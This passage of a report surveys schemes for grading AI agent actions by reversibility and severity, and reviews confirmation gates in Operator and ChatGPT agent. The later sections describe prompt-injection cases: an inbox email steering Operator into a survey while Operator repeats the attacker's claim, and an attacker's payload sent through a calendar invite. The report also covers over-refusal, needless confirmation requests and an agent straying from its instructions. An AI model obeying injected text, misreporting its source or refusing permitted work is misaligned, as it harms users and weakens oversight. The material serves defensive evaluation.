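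Each step in the sequence gets a score from 0 to 1. If another tool exactly reverses the action, or the same tool can reverse it under a stated condition, the score is *w*, the note-writer's confidence in that claim. If the action can only be compensated for, the score is *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* represents something like a cancellation fee. Using up something irreplaceable or sending a message to someone outside scores zero. The whole sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step reduces it to zero. In the main experiment, the software blocked anything that scored below 0.80.

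Kang and colleagues count rebooking a cancelled flight as compensation rather than exact restoration, because the new booking has a different reservation number. Compensation can still pass the threshold. For example, a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 give a score of 0.81. Compensation was the weakest step in about a third of the 979 recovery plans that POLAR accepted in one set of logs, so acceptance did not mean that the agent could restore the prior state.

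Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. The clearest gains were on airline tasks, where four of the models improved by 0.11 to 0.18. Qwen3-8B, for instance, went from 0.35 to 0.46. The two models that had done best without POLAR got worse.

On retail tasks, five of the six models did worse with POLAR, one of them by 0.24. The software often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may well have asked for. An action can be impossible to undo and still be what the user wants. The scheme also gives a score of zero to handing a customer to a human, which is often the cautious choice.

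It is also unclear whether the search for inverse actions produced the airline gains. Kang and colleagues tried a version that treated an action as reversible only if another tool could undo it exactly. The airline system had no such tools, so this version blocked nearly every change. It still improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Refusing to act may by itself account for much of the benefit.

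POLAR never carried out the inverse sequences it found. The Git and database experiments suggest that some of them could fail, or could succeed but harm someone else. The search is still useful because it shows a reviewer which recovery path the developer is relying on, and the reviewer can then test that path.

### When the user changes their mind

An agent may also need to undo an action that was right at the time, because the user has since changed the instructions. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) studies this case and sorts actions into four classes. *Idempotent* actions leave the outside world unchanged, a narrower meaning than in MCP. *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse, *compensable* ones have an acceptable remedy, and *irreversible* ones have neither.

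The paper's main argument is that an agent's past actions limit how well it can adapt, however capable the model is. If an action conflicts with new instructions but is compensable, the agent has to remedy it. If the action is irreversible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the new instructions. A more capable model might avoid the action, but it cannot recall a delivered email. Developers can make adapting easier by adding ways to cancel or correct actions, or by putting irreversible steps last.

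Zhai and colleagues summarize a task by its *reversibility ratio*, the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible. An agent with 12 tools, three of which send messages or make payments, would have a ratio of 0.75. The ratio is easy to calculate before launch, but it gives a payment tool the same weight whether the agent uses it once a year or in every task. It also counts creating a file as reversible because the file can be deleted, but deleting it would also remove anything a colleague has since added.

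When a user changes the instructions partway through a task, a method called the Revision Absorber finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions. The agent returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for what followed where it can, and makes a new plan. In one test, a user changed an indoor dinner to an outdoor barbecue after the agent had sent out a proposal. The agent kept eight earlier steps and had to compensate only for the proposal.

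In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, divided equally between this method and six other policies, the method scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality. Starting from scratch scored 3.17, a difference small enough to be chance, but it discarded about 11 completed steps per run, while the method discarded fewer than one. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the method scored 2.07, no better than the 2.08 of an agent that ignored the new instructions. All the tools were simulated, so no real recipients had to make sense of a proposal and then a correction.

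The three schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, because the agent can send a correction. POLAR gives outbound messages a score of zero, and Waghmare and Sufi put intentional delivery to outsiders in R4. A correction is enough if the email gave the wrong time for a dinner, but not if it sent a bank statement to a thief. A developer who must rate a sending tool before launch doesn't know which kind of email it will send, so the stricter class is the safer default.

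### Earlier work on resets and side effects

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards, faced these problems before AI assistants had access to email. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) trained an agent both to do its task and to return to its starting point, and blocked any action that seemed unlikely to allow a return. In a small grid world, a stricter threshold cut the number of manual resets by 78%. The approach depends on the agent recognizing a trap in time. When Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested it in *REVERSAL-BENCH* on a navigation task with an inescapable trap, the agent got stuck in almost every run at the hardest setting. Returning to the start is also a poor goal when other people are making changes. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018)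 describe an agent in a sushi restaurant that takes a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, because eating is irreversible. They instead compare the result of each action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing at that step. They also found that a penalty based only on whether the agent can get back is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, measures how much harder an action makes it to reach each possible state and averages this over all states, so breaking more vases brings a larger penalty.

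## Schemes that grade actions by how much harm they can do

A scale of reversibility can rank a trivial mistake above a serious one, because it measures only how hard an action is to undo. *Severity* is how much harm an action does if it is wrong, whether or not anyone can undo it. Four mistakes that an assistant might make show that an action can rate high on one measure and low on the other.

| | Someone can put it right | Nobody can put it right |
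|---|---|---|
| Little harm | Deleting a scratch file that is still in the trash | Sending an email with a harmless typo |
| Serious harm | Transferring a large sum that the bank can recall | Emailing a medical record to a stranger |

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into classes from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They would probably put the email with the typo in R4, because an outsider has received it, and the transfer in R3, because getting the money back takes the bank's help. Yet almost anyone would rather send the email, because the user's rent payment may bounce before the bank recalls the money, and the recall could fail if the recipient has already withdrawn it.

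An action counts as consequential if it is hard to undo, so the term, taken literally, covers nearly every email, including the one with the typo. A measure of severity should distinguish the typo from the medical record.

### Who bears the harm, and what they can do about it

A mistaken message can harm the sender, the recipient or someone it mentions. If an assistant emails a patient's record to the wrong address, the patient bears most of the harm, even if they have never used the assistant. The sender can ask the recipient to delete the record but cannot check that they did.

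When an assistant spends money, the first loss usually falls on the user or their employer. The loss can be measured in money, which makes spending relatively easy to grade and cap. A buyer can often cancel an order, get a refund or dispute a card payment, but a bank transfer to a fraudster is much harder to recover. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts agents' actions into twelve classes and labels moving funds as irreversible. That is a sensible default for a bank, since nobody knows in advance whether a transfer can be recovered.

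A deletion harms whoever needed the data, and the amount deleted is a poor guide to the harm. A computer can regenerate 10,000 cached thumbnails in a few minutes, but a company that loses the only copy of a signed contract could lose a lawsuit as a result. The remedy is a backup, if one exists and the person harmed can get access to it. If a shop's assistant deletes a customer's records, the customer depends on the shop to restore them.

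A change to access may cause no harm at first but serious harm later. If an assistant shares a folder with the wrong person, the harm depends on what that person does next, and it affects everyone whose information is in the folder. The owner can revoke the access but can't take back any copies. *Agent Reliability Profiles* ranks changes to permissions and infrastructure above moving funds because they are "risk-amplifying", and ranks creating new agents or giving them credentials highest. A faulty change to a running system can also affect thousands of people at once, and customers locked out of a website can only wait for its engineers to fix it.

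The person who approves an action is therefore often not the person it could hurt. A user can reasonably accept the risk of overpaying for a hotel, but has less standing to accept the risk that a patient's information will leak.

### Tools, sessions and whole use cases

In January 2025 about 140 experts met at a workshop to discuss how to classify the tools that agents use. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* lists seven approaches they raised, including classifying tools by what they do, whether they have write access and how well someone can monitor them. Another approach was to classify tools by risk, with severity and reversibility treated as separate questions.

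NIST did not turn those questions into a scale. Its functional categories, which Stein used to sort published tools, have no levels of risk. A second table combines three degrees of permission (read-only, constrained write and write) with trusted and untrusted environments. Browser use, for example, is constrained writing in an untrusted environment. The table helps developers describe a product, but it does not match any of these combinations to particular safeguards. In January 2026 NIST asked developers and researchers for evidence to inform voluntary guidelines on agent security.

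Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) went further with a framework for agentic AI. It launched the framework in the same month, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* records, and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a company assesses a whole use case. Five factors affect how severe a failure would be: the domain, access to sensitive data, access to external systems, the scope of the agent's actions (including whether it can write data as well as read it) and reversibility.

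IMDA therefore treats how hard an action is to undo as part of its severity, but it lists high-stakes and irreversible actions separately when discussing human approval. The high-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and making final decisions in healthcare, while the irreversible ones include permanently deleting data, sending communications and making payments. IMDA also suggests human approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

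IMDA sets no fixed number of levels, but one of its case studies has three. Dayos, a Singapore company, built an agent to handle its internal IT help requests and scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review every step. The agent resolves the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. For the next 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new releases of live software.

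The consequences of each tier are clear, but some of the sorting seems doubtful. Granting an access request usually changes someone's permissions, yet Dayos puts access requests in the lowest tier and permission changes in the highest. It also puts password resets in the lowest tier because it considers everything there reversible, and a reviewer audits a sample biweekly. An impostor who got an employee's password reset could do lasting damage before the next audit, even though the reset itself is easy to reverse.

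Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) avoids severity levels altogether. Meta looks at a session, meaning a stretch of work in which the model keeps the same material in its working memory, and at three properties an agent might have:

- it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these in any session. If a task needs all three, the agent should act only with supervision from a person or some other reliable check.

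The rule builds on Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property includes changing state, so it covers an agent that could delete files as well as one that could leak them. Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads strangers' messages, sees private mail and can send replies. A developer could make it comply by letting it read only trusted senders' messages, keeping it away from private data, or having a person check any message to an untrusted recipient.

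A developer can check most of this before launch, which makes the rule easier to apply than a severity scale. It is also less precise, since labelling an email and emptying a bank account both count as changing state. The rule is aimed only at prompt injection. One of Meta's examples, a coding agent that can change a company's live systems, complies because it reads only trusted data. Such an agent could still delete a live database by mistake, and Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' own errors.

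### Two severity scales that leave out the amount of harm

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades a completed agent run by the worst thing an attacker got the agent to do, on a seven-level scale. L0 means no harmful effect, and L1 means a safeguard blocked the attempt. A reversible action that affects only the user is L2, and an irreversible one is L3. An action that reaches someone else is L4, one that gives someone new access is L5, and a chain of increasingly harmful actions is L6.

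Grading actions by potential harm can reveal risks that a count of successful attacks misses. In one test on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, a defence removed dangerous tools, including the one for sending email, from an agent running on GPT-4o mini. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 40% to zero. But in one run the agent delivered the attacker's payload by inviting the attacker's address to a calendar event, which the benchmark missed because it checked only for an email. Developers who withhold a sending tool should therefore also check whether the remaining tools can send messages.

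This scale measures whom an action reaches and whether anyone can undo it, although Owiredu-Ashley calls it a severity scale. An email to the attacker is L4 whether it contains a lunch menu or a medical record, while permanently deleting all of a user's files is only L3.

The "tool severity" table in *Recursive Governance* (2026) also leaves out how much harm a mistake would do. Its weights combine write access with reversibility: 0.5 for a tool that reads internal data, 1 for one that reads from an outside service, 2.5 for a reversible write and 5 for an irreversible one.

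*Recursive Governance* identifies a problem for anyone grading a whole feature, which is how to combine the scores of its tools. With a plain sum, 20 tools that read internal data would score 10, the same as two that make wire transfers. The paper therefore replaces the sum with a bounded score that treats the breadth of an agent's access separately from its severity.

ChatGPT's app permissions and the scheme in *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) also grade individual actions before they happen. *WebGuard* is a dataset of actions on real websites, with a risk label for each.

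| Scheme | What it grades | Levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | A tool and its environment | Three degrees of permission, two environments | No set consequence |
| Dayos, in IMDA | A type of IT request | Three | Automate, get approval, or leave to people |
| Meta | A session | Three properties, at most two allowed | Supervision if all three are present |
| Owiredu-Ashley | A completed run | Seven | A comparison of defences afterwards |
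| *Recursive Governance* | An agent's set of tools | Four weights | A contribution to the agent's risk score |
| ChatGPT's app permissions | An action in a connected app | Low-risk and higher-risk | Go ahead, ask or refuse |
| Zheng and colleagues | An action on a web page | Three | A pause above a level the user chooses |

The unit a scheme grades determines what the grader can know. A developer can apply the NIST table before anyone uses the product. ChatGPT's permissions can depend on a message's recipient and content, but only if something judges each action correctly.

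### ChatGPT's app permissions

On June 8, 2026, OpenAI replaced the "Action consent" setting for workplace accounts with one called "App permissions". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list three options, which an administrator can set for the whole workplace or for individual apps. In the same month, OpenAI (2026) gave personal accounts a similar choice. OpenAI has since renamed the options and added a fourth.

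| June 2026 | ChatGPT asks before | Closest current option |
|---|---|---|
| Always ask | Reading or changing anything | Always ask |
| Any changes | Making any change | Allow read actions |
| Important actions (default) | Actions it judges important | Allow low-risk actions |
| Not among the three named | No further approval for supported actions | Allow all actions |

Under the default setting, "Important actions", ChatGPT reads from apps automatically but asks the user before taking any action that might have "a meaningful effect outside ChatGPT", reveal sensitive information or be hard to reverse. The first two criteria are mostly about severity and the third is about reversibility, so together they come close to a test of whether an action is consequential.

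"Any changes" separates reading from writing, so a user can predict from what a tool does whether ChatGPT will ask first. "Important actions" relies instead on a judgement of risk. ChatGPT would ask before renaming a file in a connected drive under "Any changes", but might not under the default. Without the word "meaningful", the first test would cover every write.

The current help article doesn't use the word. It gives much the same three grounds for extra review, but the first is only that an action can "affect another service". Its examples range from purchases and changes to security settings down to creating a file, one of the mildest kinds of write. Since the article states only that such actions *may* need review, a user can't tell whether ChatGPT will ask before creating a file. OpenAI also gives no figures there for how often the judgement is right.

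ChatGPT may also refuse a higher-risk action instead of asking about it. The "Allow all actions" option removes most of the remaining prompts, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. This option is not in the standard menus for a whole account or workplace, but it may be available for a single app or connected account.

Users can also loosen the settings from within an approval request. Choosing "Allow low-risk actions" approves the pending action and lets ChatGPT take future low-risk actions through the same account without asking. Some users also see "Always allow", which OpenAI does not offer to members of managed workplaces or for actions that need extra safety review.

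None of these options changes what an app has permission to do. OpenAI says that removing an app's access requires disconnecting it. Moving a workplace from "Any changes" to "Important actions" adds no write access but lets ChatGPT make more changes without anyone's approval. Turning on Claude's Auto mode has the same effect.

OpenAI's descriptions do not yet fully reflect this shift. The *App Security Whitepaper* (June 2026) states in one passage that ChatGPT requires confirmation before external write actions. In another, it lists asking "only before important or potentially sensitive actions" among the settings an administrator can choose. Both passages can be true only if every external write counts as important or the administrator has picked a stricter setting. A customer who read only the first passage would expect more requests for approval than the default may produce.

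### How well models judge risk on websites

WebGuard gives some idea of how hard this kind of judgement is. Trained annotators explored 193 websites and rated 4,939 actions, such as clicking a particular button. Typing a review without submitting it is SAFE. Adding an item to a cart is LOW, the label for minor, reversible consequences that affect only the user. Posting the review, booking a test drive, deleting an account and sending an email are all HIGH. That label covers consequences that are significant *or* irreversible, so the email with a typo and the leaked medical record both get it.

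Zheng and colleagues showed models a page and a proposed action and asked them to choose the label. They report that leading models of the time were right less than 60% of the time. Recall, the share of HIGH actions that a model labelled HIGH, matters more for safety because each miss could let a risky action go ahead without a pause. OpenAI's o3 correctly labelled between 26% and 51% of HIGH actions, depending on the websites and on whether it saw a screenshot or a text version of the page. The smaller GPT-4o mini correctly labelled 78% of HIGH actions in one test but fewer than 7% of LOW actions, so it was probably raising far too many alarms.

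Training on the labels raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, from 37% to 80%. Its recall for HIGH actions rose from 20% to 76%, so it still missed nearly one in four. On social and entertainment sites, which the training data had left out, recall was 67%. Zheng and colleagues consider even 95% intolerable for financial and legal actions, because one risky action in 20 could go undetected.

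Models also flagged harmless steps. One labelled a "Checkout" button HIGH, although clicking it did not necessarily place an order. Another error occurred on the early pages of a US passport application, where nothing is final until the applicant presses Submit. In both cases the model seems to have reacted to the page's topic rather than the click's effect.

These models are now well over a year old, and newer ones have done better on a related task. Owiredu-Ashley had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash grade 188 recorded runs from L0 to L6. Their grades matched those of a rule-based program in 86% to 97% of cases. The task was easier, because the models could see what the agent had already done, and half of the runs were harmless. All three missed every chain of escalating actions, grading it by its worst single step. A system that approves actions one at a time could easily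 miss such chains too.

ChatGPT's desktop app has a related mode in which an automatic reviewer decides on requests for additional access. OpenAI warns that the reviewer "can make mistakes".

### Who decides what counts as severe

The main objection to grading by severity is that severity depends on context, so someone has to judge it and may judge it badly. Editing a spreadsheet is trivial unless a company pays salaries from it. NIST similarly warns that any classification by risk depends on how a company deploys the tool. Grading by reversibility has the same problem, as the disagreements over Waghmare and Sufi's middle classes showed, but severity also involves values. Two people can agree on exactly what a leaked email contained and still disagree about how bad the leak was.

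One reply is to grade each use of a tool, including the inputs, instead of the tool as a whole. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) puts adding a private calendar event in the second of four tiers, and moving a meeting and notifying everyone invited in the third. A bulk deletion can move up a tier if it has no filter to limit what it removes. Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's case studies, can ask for fresh approval if a command resembles one the developer has already allowed but looks riskier. These methods rely on context available to the software, so they help less when only the people involved know that a meeting matters.

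Another approach is to compare the action with the task. *OSGuard* (2026) counts an action as unsafe if it risks consequential effects beyond what the task requires. Deleting a folder would be fine if the user had asked for that, but unsafe if they had asked the assistant to rename it. This would catch an agent that strays from its instructions, as the one in Summer Yue's inbox did. But it tests whether an action fits the request, not how much is at stake. If a user types the wrong account number for a large transfer, the transfer matches what they asked for, but an approval request would give them a second chance to notice the mistake.

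It also helps to separate predicting a consequence from deciding whether to accept it. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) describes a test in which a model receives the user's goal, a security policy, a web page and a proposed action. The model must predict the result, point to the evidence, rate the consequence as safe or unsafe, and decide under the policy whether to execute, ask or block. A company that kept the two steps apart could tell whether a bad decision came from a wrong prediction or a lax policy. People still have to write the policy, but they can do it in advance, and others can read it and object.

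Fixed limits need less judgement at the moment of action. OpenAI lets workplace administrators restrict a tool's inputs, for example by letting ChatGPT send email only to approved domains. IMDA suggests that users could require approval for purchases above a certain amount. Because software enforces such limits, a prompt injection can't get past them just by misleading the model. But a limit on domains would not stop an assistant from sending a medical record to the wrong colleague.

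Users could also make more of these judgements themselves, and many seem to want to. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 people tried OpenClaw, and their trust in it varied with whether an action could be undone and whether others would see it. Fifteen wanted better previews before it acted, and 13 wanted stronger confirmation prompts. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also cared about whether they could undo an action, but how closely they watched the agent depended partly on time and fatigue. Users are also poorly placed to judge harm to people they have never met.

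A developer rating a whole feature in advance lacks the details that most of these replies depend on. Severity is more useful at that stage if the feature has fixed limits. For example, a payment tool with a hard cap of $20 is less dangerous than an uncapped one, and a reviewer can confirm the cap before launch.

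## Confirmation gates in Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI considered both severity and reversibility when it decided how much freedom to give Operator, its browser assistant, and it tested how reliably Operator stopped to ask for confirmation. It repeated much of this work for ChatGPT agent, which launched in July 2025 and took over Operator's abilities. Neither product is still available, but their system cards show what a developer can measure about a confirmation gate before launch and how much the gate depends on the person who answers it.

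### Proceed, ask, supervise or refuse

OpenAI separated tasks, which are the user's goals, from actions, which are the steps a model takes to reach them. If the task is to buy shoes, the actions include searching for a pair, going to the checkout page and completing the purchase. OpenAI sorted both by how much they could harm the user or other people and by how easily someone could reverse a bad outcome. It did not publish the full policy or explain how it weighed the two factors, but the examples in the two system cards fall into four kinds of response.

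| Response | Applies to | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | Routine steps | Searching for shoes, opening the checkout page |
| Confirm | The final step of an action with outside effects | Completing a purchase, sending an email, deleting a calendar event |
| Supervise | Work on sensitive sites | Using an email account or, with ChatGPT agent, a bank account |
| Refuse | Tasks too risky to delegate | Trading stocks, transferring money between accounts |

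Refusal applies to a whole task, so it should come before the assistant has done anything. Confirmation usually comes near the end, when the order or email is ready. OpenAI had Operator refuse to buy shares because it considered the risk too great, even though buying shares is legal and most people who ask for help with it mean no harm. OpenAI had a different reason for making Operator refuse to order regulated chemicals.

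OpenAI wanted the assistant to get the user's confirmation before "finalizing actions that affect the state of the world". The word "finalizing" makes this narrower than a test of write access. The assistant could fill a shopping cart or save a draft without asking, although both are writes. It asks at about the point where the user would find it harder to back out.

OpenAI relied on the model's training for most of these responses. On an ordinary web page, the same kind of click can open a menu or place an order, so the model had to recognize consequential clicks and stop before making them. A connected app is easier to control because the software can hold any call to a sending tool until the user approves it.

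Supervision, which OpenAI calls *watch mode*, did not depend on the model in this way. On certain sites, such as email services, the software paused Operator whenever the user became inactive or left the page. In ChatGPT agent, watch mode turned on when the agent entered a sensitive context, such as a logged-in bank account, and stayed on for the rest of the run. Watch mode could detect that the user was present but not whether they were paying attention. It also removed much of the benefit of delegating, since users can't do much else while they watch an assistant sort their email.

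### How often Operator made mistakes, and how often it asked

To find out how many mistakes the safeguards had to catch, OpenAI ran Operator without them on 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as shopping and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Someone could easily reverse eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

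- an email to the wrong recipient;
- two cases of labels wrongly removed from emails in bulk;
- a reminder to take medication, set for the wrong date;
- the wrong item in a food delivery order.

These five errors differ in how much harm they could do and how easily they can be reversed. Nobody can recall the email, but someone with a record of the labels could restore them. The food order probably cost a few dollars. The wrong date for medication could be the most harmful of the five, although the user can correct it in seconds if they notice in time. By grouping these errors, OpenAI counted an error as serious if it was either harmful or hard to reverse, much as the definition of a consequential action does.

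OpenAI then tested the finished model on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action. Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, a measure known as *confirmation recall*. In one example, a user asked it to delete all emails labeled as GitHub notifications. Operator selected them, said it was about to delete them and asked whether to proceed.

OpenAI calls the 92% an average and doesn't give results for each category. If OpenAI averaged the categories' scores, Operator could have reached 92% without ever asking for confirmation in one category, as long as it asked about 97% of the time in the other 19.

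Operator was supposed to refuse some tasks outright, such as banking transactions and high-stakes decisions, and it refused 94% of these in a test using artificially generated requests. OpenAI also estimated that its safeguards, mainly confirmations, reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%, but it did not explain how it arrived at that number.

In May 2025 OpenAI (2025) replaced Operator's original model, which was based on GPT-4o, with one based on o3, a newer reasoning model. On the same confirmation test, recall rose to 94%, and the new model asked for confirmation before every financial transaction. OpenAI also reviewed nine scenarios by hand for leaks of private data and found little remaining risk, most of which it expected confirmations to address.

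### ChatGPT agent's results

OpenAI reported confirmation recall of 91.0% for ChatGPT agent but called this an underestimate, because a large fraction of the recorded failures were "false negatives". This seems to mean that the agent behaved correctly in those cases but was marked as failing. OpenAI did not say how large the fraction was. If half of the recorded failures were scoring errors, true recall would be 95.5%.

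OpenAI also tested three kinds of action that it considered critical. The agent asked for confirmation every time before completing a financial transaction or editing permissions (on a document in cloud storage, for example), and 99.9% of the time before sending a high-stakes message. The misses in the general test were therefore probably concentrated among less serious actions, as a developer should want, so the headline figure of 91% likely makes the agent look riskier than it was. OpenAI did not state how many cases each critical test contained, so it is hard to tell how close to perfect the agent was.

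ChatGPT agent, the newer and more widely available product, did worse on refusals than both versions of Operator. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, compared with 92% for the original Operator and 98% for the o3 version.

If the agent failed to refuse an account transfer, it might still have asked the user to confirm it, given its perfect score on financial transactions. But OpenAI did not say whether that test included account transfers, which the agent was never supposed to make. A confirmation request would also protect the user less than a refusal, because someone who has just asked for a transfer expects to be asked about it and may not check every digit of the account number.

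Small differences in confirmation recall between the cards mean little, because OpenAI has reported different figures for the same models. The July card lists 90.8% for the original Operator model and 92.1% for the o3 version, while earlier documents listed 92% and 94%. OpenAI did not explain the change, which could come from a revised test, different scoring or chance. By the July figures, ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation about as reliably as Operator.

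OpenAI also checked by hand whether the agent would mistakenly share sensitive data, and the agent passed all eight tests. With so few tests, an agent that failed 30% of the time would still pass them all about once in 17 attempts.

### How many harmful errors get past a gate

A confirmation gate prevents a mistake only if the assistant asks and the user then notices that something is wrong. Suppose that without safeguards an assistant makes *b* harmful errors per 100 tasks. It asks about a share *c* of them, which is *bc* errors. Users notice and stop a share *v* of the bad actions they are asked about, which is *bcv* errors. The number remaining is

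*b* − *bcv* = *b*(1 − *cv*).

The Operator system card suggests *b* = 5 and *c* = 0.92. OpenAI gives no value for *v*, which depends on how carefully people read confirmation requests in everyday use.

| Share of bad actions that users notice (*v*) | Harmful errors left per 100 tasks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 |
| 90% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 4.1 |

At 0.4 errors per 100 tasks, someone who gives the assistant ten tasks a week can expect about two harmful errors a year. If they notice only half of the bad actions, they can expect about 14.

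OpenAI estimated that risk fell by about 90%. The formula gives a proportional reduction of *cv*, so with *c* at 0.92, a 90% reduction in the number of errors would require users to catch nearly 98% of the mistakes shown to them. OpenAI may have calculated risk differently, for example by giving more weight to severe errors.

Improving recall has limited value if users are inattentive. When they notice half of the bad actions, raising recall from 92% to 100% only reduces the remaining errors from 2.7 to 2.5. Raising the share they notice from 50% to 75% reduces them to about 1.6, even with recall unchanged. Making the question clearer could therefore prevent more harm than asking it more reliably. Operator's question about the GitHub emails, for example, did not list the emails, so the user would have had to check the selection on the screen.

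All of these figures depend on the estimate of 5 harmful errors per 100 tasks, which is very uncertain. If the 100 requests were a random sample of real use, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1.6 to 11.3 per 100. Between 0.1 and 0.9 would then remain if users were perfectly attentive, and between 0.9 and 6.1 if they noticed half. But the requests were OpenAI's guess at what people would ask for, so the real uncertainty is larger.

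The calculation also assumes that Operator's policy required confirmation for all five harmful errors. It clearly did for the email, and almost certainly for the food order. OpenAI does not list the 20 categories, so it is less clear whether the policy covered removing labels or setting a reminder. If it covered neither, three errors per 100 tasks would go through without a confirmation request, and about 3.2 would remain even if users caught every error they were asked to confirm.

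Another assumption is that the assistant is as likely to ask when it is making a mistake as when it is not. The same misunderstanding could sometimes cause both the error and the failure to ask. A model that mistakes a "Send" button for a "Save draft" button would not treat the click as one that needs confirmation. Recall for harmful errors could then be lower than the 92% OpenAI measured across risky actions in general.

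The formula leaves out watch mode and refusals, which would prevent some further errors. It also counts every error a user catches as fixed, although someone who spots the wrong recipient might choose another wrong one.

### Needless questions

An assistant could get perfect confirmation recall by asking before every click, so readers also need to know how often it asks unnecessarily. Neither card reports this.

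OpenAI did publish figures on how often other safeguards intervened unnecessarily. In the May 2025 addendum, it reported that the original Operator wrongly refused 30% of the acceptable requests in one test, while the o3 version wrongly refused 13%. It also reported that a separate monitor, which paused Operator when the screen seemed to contain a prompt injection, flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. A similar count for confirmations would have been useful, because an unnecessary question takes the user's time and may make them less careful with the next one.

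If needless questions make users less careful, a change that improves recall could increase harm. Suppose a developer raises recall from 92% to 99% by making the assistant ask much more often, and tired users then notice only 50% of the bad actions they are asked to confirm, down from 60%. If the assistant would otherwise make five harmful errors per 100 tasks, the number that get through would rise from 2.2 to 2.5, even though the published recall figure would look much better.

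Both confirmation tests measured only whether the model asked for confirmation. Neither card reports an experiment in which people decided whether to approve actions, some of them wrong. Such an experiment would give a value for *v* and show which requests people misread. A developer could run it without a finished product by showing participants recorded requests.

OpenAI later began to track a related behaviour. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations" among several deceptive behaviours. The company estimates how often these occur by having a new model answer the last message in past ChatGPT conversations. This method could detect a model that stalls by asking permission for something the user has already requested, but it does not measure how often an assistant interrupts someone who is booking a flight.

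### Why OpenAI also used gates against prompt injection

OpenAI introduced confirmations mainly to catch the model's own mistakes, but it also counted them as a defence against prompt injection. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI lists them alongside safety training, automated monitors, watch mode, limits on the terminal's network access and launching with ChatGPT's memory turned off. It had earlier described confirmations, watch mode and refusals as "base layers" of protection for the o3 version of Operator.

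The reasoning is that a gate can stop an attack that nobody has detected. An assistant that has been misled into emailing a stranger should still ask before sending, as it would with any email, and the user can refuse without knowing about the attack. A monitor has to recognize the attack, and attackers can keep changing the wording.

This protection was useful because Operator's model could not reliably resist attacks on its own. OpenAI tested it on 31 scenarios that had fooled earlier versions. Without safeguards, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding warnings to its instructions reduced this to 47%, and the final model's rate was 23%. OpenAI manually reviewed the remaining cases and considered only one truly concerning, which the separate monitor caught. The monitor's detection rate was 79% until OpenAI updated it during testing, after which it detected all but one of 77 attacks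 that testers had devised.

OpenAI's example of a blocked attack also shows how a gate can fail. A user asked Operator to check their email, and the inbox contained a message with instructions for Operator to complete a survey. Operator stopped and asked for permission, but it described the message as an email from the user with a survey they had requested. A user who had sent no such email would probably refuse, but someone in a hurry might assume they had forgotten about it, because Operator had repeated the attacker's false claim as fact.

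An attack may also stop the model from asking for confirmation. In both products the model itself decided whether to ask, so text that could mislead it about what to do could also mislead it about whether the user had already agreed. The published recall figures come from a test of how the model handled risky actions, and OpenAI did not report a separate figure for actions prompted by an attacker. Confirmation gates would also do little to prevent leaks through web addresses, since opening a page does not normally need approval. OpenAI relied more on training and monitors to prevent those leaks.

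### What became of the two products

Operator's website has closed, and its functions moved into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's help article *ChatGPT agent* states that this product is no longer available either and directs people to ChatGPT Work for long tasks. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July 2026 as an agent that can work across connected apps and files. In the same month, it announced the end of its web browser, Atlas, and moved the browser's ability to act on web pages into ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, according to *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*.

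OpenAI kept the confirmation gates after the products ended, but changed how they work. Until early 2026, it trained a single confirmation policy into the model. With GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026, it instead trained the model to follow a policy written in its instructions. OpenAI writes one part of that policy, which covers high-risk actions. Outside developers who build products on the model can write another part to adjust when the assistant asks for confirmation.

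OpenAI can now correct a gap in its policy by editing text, without retraining the model. A company using the model to test its own website can have it stop for confirmation less often, and a bank can have it stop more often. But a recall figure applies only to a particular model and policy together. If OpenAI or a developer rewrites the policy, users could get a very different gate from the one OpenAI tested.

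### Recall from 2025 to 2026

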